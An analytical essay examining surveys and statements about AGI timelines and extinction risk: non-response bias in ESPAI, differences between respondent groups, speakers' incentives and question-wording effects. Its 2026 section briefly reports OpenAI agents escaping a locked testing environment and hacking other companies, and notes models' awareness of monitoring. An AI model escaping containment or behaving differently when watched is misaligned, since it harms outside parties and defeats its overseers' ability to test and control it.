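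People can also decline a survey because of their opinions. In 2024 the survey team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Of the 12 who used it, two said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent harm they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention from present ones. Grace thinks it unlikely but possible that around 10% of non-respondents decline for such reasons. If they did, and all of them would have answered below 5%, while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share of all invited researchers who would answer 5% or above would again be about 53%.

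The 5% median did not come from committed campaigners or from sceptics dropping out, so the charge fails in its crude form. But a researcher who has barely thought about AI risk can still have a hunch about it, and that hunch may affect whether they think an email about the future of AI is worth fifteen minutes. The 5% median among people who had thought little about the risk can't rule this out, because they had also chosen to answer.

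### What the missing 85% could change

It is possible to work out how strong such a tendency would have to be. Let p be the share of all invited researchers who would give at least 5%, and let k be how many times as often these people answer as everyone else. Their share of the sample, s, then follows from

s / (1 − s) = k × p / (1 − p)

The sample median reaches 5% once s is at least one half, which requires k to be at least (1 − p)/p. If only 30% of the population gives 5% or more, k must be at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. At that ratio, with an overall response rate of 15%, 25% of the more worried researchers would have replied and just under 11% of the rest.

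ESPAI's result on the long-run question was 58%, however, and reaching that figure takes a larger imbalance.

| True share giving at least 5% | k needed for a sample median of 5% | k needed for ESPAI's 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The invitation didn't mention risk, so it would be hard to explain why more worried researchers would respond at 3.2 times the rate of less worried ones. A ratio of 1.4 would be easier to explain, since response rates differed by more than that between men and women. With that ratio, the true share of researchers who would give 5% or more could be slightly under half, and the true median would then be below 5%. Without any assumption about the people who did not answer, the share could be anywhere from 9%, which is the roughly 1,600 respondents who gave 5% or more as a fraction of everyone with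 a working address, to 94%, if everyone who did not answer agreed with them.

In 2019 another team, Baobao Zhang and colleagues, wrote to 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML and got 524 replies (20%). Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome in that survey was 2%. ESPAI found a median of 5% among authors from the same two conferences in both 2016 and 2022. Opinion may have dipped and recovered, or different people may have answered. Either way, the difference gives some reason for caution about treating 5% as the median researcher's opinion. It seems safer to say that a large minority of AI authors, and quite possibly a majority, put the risk at 5% or higher.

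### Larger and newer surveys

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, and its FAQ lists the results as coming soon. The FAQ also compares ESPAI's methods with those of a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents than ESPAI 2023 and a response rate of 4%. These figures imply roughly 4,250 responses to about 100,000 invitations.

The extra answers added very little precision. If a survey draws people at random, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 1.9 percentage points with 2,778 answers and 1.5 points with 4,250. Meanwhile, the share of people whose opinion is unknown rose from 85% to 96%. Grace also complains that O'Donovan and colleagues apparently discarded a fifth of the completed surveys, did not explain clearly how they chose the population, and seem to have reported no attempt to measure non-response bias. Grace is hardly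 a neutral judge of a rival survey, but the response rates alone are enough reason to prefer ESPAI as a guide to what AI authors think.

A survey from November 2026 found more alarm. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The nearest figure from ESPAI 2023 is 35%, the share who said that somewhat or much slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may well have changed their minds in the three years between the surveys, but the questions differ, and the people who answered may differ too. If opinion had stayed at 35%, supporters of a slowdown would need to respond 1.9 times as often as everyone else to make up half of a sample.

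### Groups recruited in other ways

ESPAI's organisers tried to reach a whole profession. Other surveys start from a conference, a few organisations or an audience, and comparing them gives some idea of how much the initial choice of whom to ask can change an estimate.

The cleanest comparison of timelines is in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey that asked several groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Across all respondents, the median date for a 50% chance fell between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts lists the results by group. The 72 respondents from a 2012 conference on AGI gave median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2065 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The 26 respondents from the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a general society of AI researchers, gave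 2020, 2050 and 2093. An earlier poll of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference also gave 2040 for a 50% chance, though it asked about passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's).

The AGI enthusiasts gave dates ten years earlier than the Greek researchers for a 50% chance of AGI and 28 years earlier for a 90% chance, but no earlier for a 10% chance. Both groups thought AGI might come soon, but they disagreed about how long it could plausibly take. The samples were small, so the exact gaps are not very reliable. The response rate was 65% for the AGI conference and only 10% for the Greek association. The higher rate makes the conference poll a better guide to the views of people at AGI conferences, but not to those of AI researchers.

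Estimates of risk vary far more with the group.

| Group | How people came to be asked | Answers | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Published at one of six venues | 2,778 of 18,459 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Safety researchers, 2021 | Worked on long-term AI topics at selected organisations | 44 of about 117 | 20% and 30% on two questions |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Attended a summit on existential risk | 59 who agreed to publication | 25% |
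| Harvard audience, 2026 | Came to a talk on extinction from AI | 89 of about 180 | 40–60% before the talk, 60–80% after |

The questions differed between the surveys. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, ran the second row's survey of safety researchers. In May 2021 he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted. The future can be much worse than it might have been without human extinction, so people are likely to give higher answers to these questions than to ESPAI's.

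Even among safety researchers, the mix of employers affected the results. On the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, the median answer was 70% among the five respondents who gave MIRI as their employer and 26% among those from OpenAI. Leaving out MIRI respondents and everyone who named no employer lowers the overall mean from about 40% to 28%, but the median only from 30% to 26%.

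A second team surveyed an overlapping set of organisations at about the same time and found a median of 10%, although its question also covered catastrophes from the misuse of AI, which should have raised the answers. Only one of its 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of Bensinger's 27. The second team also invited more people from small groups whose main subject wasn't advanced AI, and offered a list of answers that included many small probabilities. It's hard to say which of these differences mattered most. Bensinger, who knew the field well, had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved safety problems above 10%. In his survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) gave a probability above 10% on the closest question.

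Before the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, the safety leaders estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause. Their median was 25%, which happens to equal the median of the group Rosenberg and colleagues had recruited for its concern about AI. The lowest answer was 5%. In ESPAI, 42% of respondents put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, so none of the safety leaders expressed an opinion that is common among AI authors. The organisers acknowledged that their respondents had probably already concluded that existential risks deserve attention.

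The same 59 leaders gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, and half of their dates fell between 2031 and 2036. The 2023 ESPAI date was 2047, but selection can't explain the whole gap, because the leaders answered more than two years later and were asked about an easier milestone, AI that could fully automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

Some surveys mix several kinds of expert, and the proportions of each affect the average answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) sampled mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the participants in an AI safety fellowship. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied. Of those who replied, 66% were academics, 16% were industry professionals and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree)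 and were not asked for probabilities.

On the statement that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. The average for the whole sample was 3.13, just on the agreeing side of neutral. Giving the three professions equal weight would make it 2.80, on the disagreeing side, so the overall result depends on how many people from each profession were sampled. The breakdown by profession is much more informative, although it includes only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. But all three groups leaned towards the view that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% of the sample agreed.

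Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field concludes that safety advocates should begin by explaining such concepts. Learning about them may make people worry, but worried people also have more reason to read about them, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two effects.

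An event at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to doing so, because the organisers questioned the same people before and after they heard the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. The survey adapted ESPAI's wording, added an instruction to assume that AI companies go largely unimpeded, and had respondents choose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number.

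The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares report the midpoints, 50% and 70%, but much of that 20-point rise is due to the width of the ranges. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. Some people may also have raised their answers out of politeness to the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

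Most of the gap between this audience and ESPAI's respondents existed before Soares spoke. The added instruction probably explains some of it, and two and a half years of AI progress may explain some too, but the people in the room had also chosen to attend a lecture on human extinction. Nine in ten already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unlike in Field's results, people who knew little about the subject arrived about as worried as those who knew a lot. This is probably another effect of selection, since someone who knows little about AI risk and isn't worried by it has no reason to attend such a talk. The talk moved the newcomers most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did.

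## What speakers stand to gain or lose

Researchers who completed the 2023 ESPAI received $50 regardless of their answers. A chief executive who names a date for AGI on a podcast is talking to investors, recruits, customers, regulators and rivals, and some of them will act on the answer. The executive may still be right, but a listener who wants to know what the executive really believes has to consider how each possible answer would have helped or hurt the executive.

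### The builder's position

A builder's interests mostly favour early dates. On risk they pull both ways.

| What the builder wants | Effect on the stated date for AGI | Effect on the stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Earlier | Lower, unless danger makes the product sound powerful |
| Staff | Earlier | Higher, if recruits care about safety |
| Rules that rivals would struggle to meet | Earlier | Higher |
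| Freedom from regulation | Later | Lower |
| Protection from lawsuits | Little | Lower in an interview, higher in a share prospectus |
| Customers and government contracts | Little | Lower |

Forecasts of early automation can make a start-up's pitch more attractive to investors. Mechanize, for example, builds simulated tasks that AI companies use to train their models. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), called the market for automating work "absurdly large" because workers earn around $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. Those sums matter far more to an investor who expects full automation in 2035 than to one who expects it in 2116, the ESPAI date.

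Speakers can also benefit from giving warnings. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that talking about existential risk had little downside for Anthropic for five years and set it apart from other companies as the one that took safety seriously. This reputation helped with hiring, and the article mentions a researcher, Coxon, who joined in 2026 because of it. Warning that a model is dangerous also suggests that it is capable, since a model that could help someone build a weapon can presumably do useful chemistry as well.

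Some warnings support rules that would hurt competitors. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic was absent from a letter on open models and published its own position three days later. In it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training one model on large amounts of another's output. Amodei wrote about authoritarian governments and misuse, and said Anthropic had never advocated banning models that anyone can download. Whatever his reasons, a crackdown would protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators.

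But a public stance on safety can also lose a company business. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Department of War said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic after a dispute over how the armed forces could use Claude, the company's model. A customer who dislikes a company's restrictions may also dislike hearing that its products could be catastrophic, though this dispute did not involve a forecast. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand but lists legal liability, tighter regulation and slower releases among the ways safety problems could hurt investors. An executive's warning could also help a plaintiff show that the company knew about a danger.

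When a company says its own product might end humanity, some listeners take this as proof of sincerity because it seems to be against the company's interest, while others take it as a boast. Both groups assume they know whether the company gains or loses overall from the warning, but nobody has measured this. The net effect probably differs between companies. A company with a reputation for safety might lose more staff and customers by keeping quiet about danger than by warning of it, while one that sells itself on speed might be hurt by the same warning. Applying one standard correction to every builder's estimate of risk is therefore a mistake. Shifting builders' forecasts to later dates is easier to defend, although a builder who fears regulation also has some reason to name a late date.

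### Critics, interviewers and funders

Safety researchers need funders to believe that the risk is real, and AI Impacts had this in mind when it warned that its interviewees might overrate the evidence. Safety researchers benefit most when funders believe that the risk is substantial and that research can reduce it. Higher estimates therefore don't always help them, since a funder who thought catastrophe was certain would have as little reason to pay for safety research as one who thought it impossible. Many of these researchers could have found work making models more capable, so they may well have been worried about the risk before they took the job.

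Sceptics also have reputations to protect. American Affairs describes Gary Marcus as having "built a career" on the argument against scaling. Giving up that argument would hurt his reputation a good deal, just as a later date for AGI would embarrass someone who has spent years promising it by 2030. A sceptic who is developing a different kind of AI also gains if investors decide that language models are a dead end.

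Interviewers depend on access, and one who embarrasses a chief executive may find it hard to book another. They can also have money at stake, even if they have never worked for an AI lab. The American Affairs reviewer thought that never having worked for one freed Patel "from financial conflicts of interest", but Patel's own disclosures contradict this. Barnett and colleagues named him as an investor in Mechanize in April 2025, six months before his book came out. They also listed Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher and friend who joined Patel for the session of listeners' questions. In the notes to a May 2026 episode of *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Patel disclosed an investment in MatX, a chip start-up whose chief executive was the guest. Notes to other 2026 episodes promote Google's Gemini and the coding company Cursor in what look like sponsors' messages.

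All four businesses do better if spending on AI keeps growing, but it is hard to see this interest influencing what Patel says. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he recalled that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, a forecast that would hardly attract investors. He has since shortened his timeline, which he attributes to three months of debates on and off the podcast. The people he talks to may therefore affect his views more than his shares do. Patel also deserves credit for telling listeners about MatX, since a conflict of interest does less harm when they know about it.

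Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 ESPAI survey, which raises the question of whether the organisers slanted it to please them. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the organisers had little to gain by pleasing anyone. Much of the survey's funding also went to respondents, and Grace says it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to the funders to reintroduce it.

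This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate slanting, but a weaker one to the milder worry that funders can influence a field by choosing which questions get studied and who studies them, even if no researcher slants a result. If surveys about extinction are easy to fund, there will be more of them than surveys about whether AI will disappoint. The best protection is to let other people check the work. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and published the full questionnaire with the anonymised answers, so critics can check the questions for slant.

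### Builders compared with other experts

If working for a company strongly affected people's private opinions, ESPAI might show it, because the organisers had promised to anonymise the results and respondents could not use their answers to impress investors. The differences between industry and academia were small. Both groups' medians were 5% for extremely bad long-run outcomes and 15% for outcomes that were bad on balance. Industry respondents gave slightly higher chances to good outcomes, with medians of 12.75% for extremely good outcomes and 30% for outcomes that were good on balance, compared with 10% and 25% for academics.

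"Industry" here covers anyone who published at one of the venues while working for a company, including companies with no plans to build AGI. The result is therefore weak evidence about the leading labs, but it counts against the idea that academics see no danger and only companies emphasize it.

In LEAP, FRI compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on questions about the pace of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold used. FRI concluded that the groups expect largely similar futures. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those employees held unusual views, grouping them with the other 56 respondents could easily have hidden the difference.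 This may be why Field and colleagues, who interviewed people at leading companies separately, found a split between companies and universities.

The heads of the companies differ much more from the panel. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's second term. LEAP's average expert expected only 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that events had come closest to the fastest of three scenarios, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The gap could be due to sales talk, inside knowledge, or the kind of person who starts an AI company. FRI also compared selected striking public remarks by a few famous people with the typical answer of a large group, which would make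 almost any group of leaders look extreme. The leaders' forecasting record is better evidence than this comparison on whether they knew more.

An older comparison is well known for a mistaken result. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. If true, this would suggest that builders have no special knowledge, but also no special bias. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so people such as Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

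Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the results.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People working on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to place it 10 to 25 years away, though Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. Futurists made predictions much like those of the AGI researchers, even though most had no AGI project to finance. Enthusiasm for the technology may lead some people to build it and others to write about it. But futurists have their own reasons to favour early dates, since a book about the next twenty years probably sells better than one about the distant future.

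Most of those predictions came from people who had chosen to publish one. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf, suggests that such people may differ from those who answer a poll. Its one example is a 1973 poll by the AI researcher Donald Michie, in which 46 of 63 experts put adult-level AI 50 years away or more. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that public statements are less than a decade too early because of what people choose to publish, and that groups selected for optimism give dates around two decades earlier. If so, who becomes a builder affects the dates more than what builders choose to say in public. Both guesses were made when typical forecasts ran to several decades, so simply adding twenty years to a forecast made in 2026 would be a mistake.

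### How much to discount a statement

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain executive privately holds a high estimate of the risk from AI. The executive then says in public that the risk is high. How far this should move the listener depends on how much more often people with a high private estimate say such things than people without one. If that ratio is r, then

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × r

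A 40% chance means odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. If people who sincerely hold the view state it twice as often as people who don't, the odds become 1.33 and the chance rises to 57%. If they state it six times as often, the odds become 4 and the chance rises to 80%. If everyone in the executive's position would say the same thing whatever they believed, the chance stays at 40%, and this is the only case in which it is right to ignore an interested speaker completely.

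Silence is also evidence. If 60% of people with a high estimate would speak up, and 30% of the others, r is again 2 for a statement, and silence should lower the chance that a person has a high estimate from 40% to about 28%. Five statements with r = 2 would raise the chance from 40% to 96% if they were independent, but repetition adds less than that because an executive who is willing to exaggerate in one interview will probably do so in the next four. The calculation only concerns what the speaker believes, and a sincere speaker can still be badly wrong.

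Anonymity can raise r by removing the reward for saying something insincere. In Field and colleagues' interviews, the company researchers who saw a clear path to automating AI research spoke anonymously. The wish to impress investors is therefore a weaker explanation of what they said than it would be for a chief executive on a podcast, and more is left to be explained by selection and by what they had seen inside their companies. Most of Ford's guests also gave their guesses anonymously. But anonymity can't undo wishful thinking. An employee whose savings are in company shares may sincerely come to believe whatever makes the shares valuable. None of these studies asked the same builders in public and in private, which would test the effect of anonymity directly.

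The prospect of a loss raises r if it deters people who don't hold a view from stating it more than it deters people who do. Resigning over a danger is a good example, since few people would give up a well-paid job for a belief they didn't hold. A statement that brings a large reward as well as a loss is a poorer test, because an insincere speaker may accept the loss to get the reward.

### Statements from 2026

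The employees' statement that Field cited, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, all at companies building frontier models. A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported over 1,200.

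Over a thousand people signed the warning, but this is weaker evidence of worry than it would be if their employers had all opposed it. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI itself. Many employees therefore risked little by signing, and some may have signed because colleagues did. The request was also mild enough for someone who put the risk at 1% to support it. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies can express concern openly, but it gives little idea of how high their risk estimates are.

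Critics often ask why people who fear AI go on building it. The usual answer appears in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better individually by not cooperating. Every AI company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slows down alone gives its lead to the others. Worried and unworried companies may therefore both keep building, so continued building is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. For the same reason, a company gives up less by asking for a slowdown that binds everyone than by slowing down alone.

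Altman's remarks that summer are more informative because they went against his usual position, which Axios describes as that of a leading proponent of acceleration. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. An executive has reason to sound responsible after such an incident, but Altman could have done that without suggesting a slower pace for the whole industry.

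In September an Anthropic researcher quit and warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The researcher left weeks before the company sold shares to the public, and so may have given up a lot of money. The resignation is good evidence that this person was sincere, but weak evidence about the colleagues who stayed, since the most worried employees are the most likely to leave. Some who stayed were worried too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a probability above 10% that AI could kill humans within the next decade.

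Anthropic's share prospectus followed in October. It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) found that it also listed Amodei's reputation as a risk. The State of AI argues that such a document deserves more trust than an interview, because it sets out what management believes could go wrong and the company is legally liable for what it tells investors. That is a fair reason to believe the prospectus on matters of fact, but a weaker reason to infer that management thinks extinction is likely. Investors who lose money can sue over a risk that the company left out, but will find it much harder to sue over one that it overstated. A company whose managers put the chance of extinction at 0.01% might therefore include the same warning as one whose managers put it at 20%, since the warning gives no probability.

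The length of a company's risk warnings is also a poor guide to how dangerous its technology is. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 for Anthropic, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ranks second in Mills's comparison with 50,400 words, and hardly anyone considers its technology a threat to civilisation.

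The more specific admissions are more useful. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear, and said that models' unexpected behaviour and awareness of monitoring make their safety hard to assess. A company trying only to look powerful would have little reason to say that it can't fully test its own product. But the danger was also part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. In a letter in the same filing, the founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

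## How the wording of the question changes the estimate

The wording of a question can change a person's estimate, even when they are sincere and have nothing to gain from their answer. Sometimes two wordings describe different events, and the answers should then differ. At other times they describe the same event, or nearly the same one, and people still answer differently. ESPAI offers the best evidence on both effects because it gave different wordings to randomly chosen groups of respondents. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the questions must be the cause.

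### Every task and every occupation

The widest gap in ESPAI is between the estimates for HLMI, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL, when the same is true of every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the dates by which respondents gave a 50% chance were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. For both milestones, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

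On a strict reading, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks such as reading scans, cutting, stitching and deciding when to stop, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can do all of these. Fitting these tasks together is also something human workers do, so it counts as another task. The results therefore seem to describe decades in which machines do everything better than people but still can't replace them in every job. Peter (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, was puzzled to find that the first ESPAI survey implied 75 such years.

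AI Impacts asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations, so no single respondent necessarily predicted the gap between the two. The gap also appears in the median answers to the individual questions, so it does not come from the method of combining answers. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) gives these medians for the 2016 survey, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives them for the 2023 survey.

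| Median answer | Tasks, 2016 | Occupations, 2016 | Tasks, 2023 | Occupations, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 30% | 2% |

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations without choosing between them. One is that only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Those asked about FAOL may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. This difference in instructions can't explain much of the gap. Adamczewski calculated, using the survey team's own method, that the FAOL forecast reaches only 20% in 2051, when the HLMI forecast is already above 50%. If the two milestones were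 the same event and the instruction explained the whole difference, respondents would have to think disruption had at least a 60% chance of preventing it by 2051. Few people expect that much disruption to science within three decades.

The questions that came before FAOL are a more likely explanation. The organisers first asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. The most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and in the sciences (77). Someone who has just given a date for the job they think is hardest to automate can hardly expect full automation sooner. People asked about HLMI did not answer these questions first and may have pictured more ordinary tasks. If this is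 the explanation, the FAOL respondents had thought harder about what "every" includes, which is a reason to take their later date seriously.

But the gap seems to appear before respondents reach the question about all occupations. The combined 2023 forecasts for surgeons and for AI researchers are already later than the forecast for HLMI, which by definition includes everything both do. This suggests that asking about occupations at all creates a framing effect. A task may bring to mind a short piece of work with a clear end, while an occupation may bring to mind a person handling whatever comes up. Grace warned readers in 2017 that a milestone such as "math research" should come well before "math researcher", because the "-er" makes so much difference.

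An experiment could separate these explanations by asking one random group about FAOL with no questions before it, and another about HLMI after questions about a series of difficult tasks. Until someone runs it, nobody can say which date better represents what AI researchers believe. Answers to a third question slightly support the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and projected that rate forwards. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, one area of AI could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

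Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and gives them equal weight, which produces a 50% date of 2073. That is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't correct the framing effect, because nothing shows that the truth lies halfway between two inconsistent answers. His stronger argument is about what happens when researchers publish the two dates separately. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. Readers of that literature will therefore mostly have seen only the earlier date, without learning that a similar question produced a date 69 years later.

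### Four questions about catastrophe

ESPAI's questions about risk produced more consistent answers. Everyone who finished the survey estimated the chance of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes and answered one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

| Outcome | Condition | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 47% |
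| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | None | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same | Within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | HLMI exists at some point | 5% | 38% |

The question about losing control has the highest median, though it should have drawn a lower answer than the general question. The general question also covers extinction caused by AI that people still control, for example if someone used it to design a virus. People often find an outcome more believable when they hear how it might come about, which may explain the higher median.

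The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect. Many respondents chose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The share answering 10% or more differed by only four percentage points, and with samples of 661 and 1,321 people, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the same two medians appeared in 2022, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

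Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the share answering 10% or more from 47% to 41%, as it should, since some catastrophes might come later. The "extremely bad" question should have drawn the highest estimates, because it covers at least as wide a range of disasters and respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, but it drew the lowest. Unlike the other questions, it required respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them of the other ways the future could go.

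None of the four questions isolates literal extinction. Three combine it with disempowerment, and the fourth uses it only as an example. A respondent who answered 5% might put the chance that everyone dies at 4% or at 0.01%. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace explains that the organisers wanted to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. She concedes that literal extinction may account for little of the probability, because some respondents wrote in other dangers and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. News coverage often dropped the distinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

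Across four wordings, the typical respondent gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. The agreement between wordings doesn't show that 5% is accurate. All four also asked for percentages, and asking for odds instead can change risk estimates far more than these differences in wording did.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI will one day exist, which not every AI researcher accepts, and he thought people could use almost any answer to such a question to support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions, but thought the survey focused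 on how much to worry when the field needed careful analysis of each risk. Nobody asked respondents to justify their numbers, and he doubted that most had done such an analysis.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He objected that the questions mention extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when the AI would exist. He feared such vague talk would distract people from more urgent problems.

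Grace answered that surveys shouldn't study only existential risk, but that at least one should ask whether researchers think it is a concern. In the FAQ she adds that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried about it, and that the survey proves them wrong. She also notes that a random half of respondents considered more everyday harms, such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. The three questions specifically about extinction came at the end.

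Respondents were also concerned about everyday harms. Of those who rated eleven scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by the share of people expressing extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. A survey that reports these results does little to hide everyday harms, whatever journalists quote from it.

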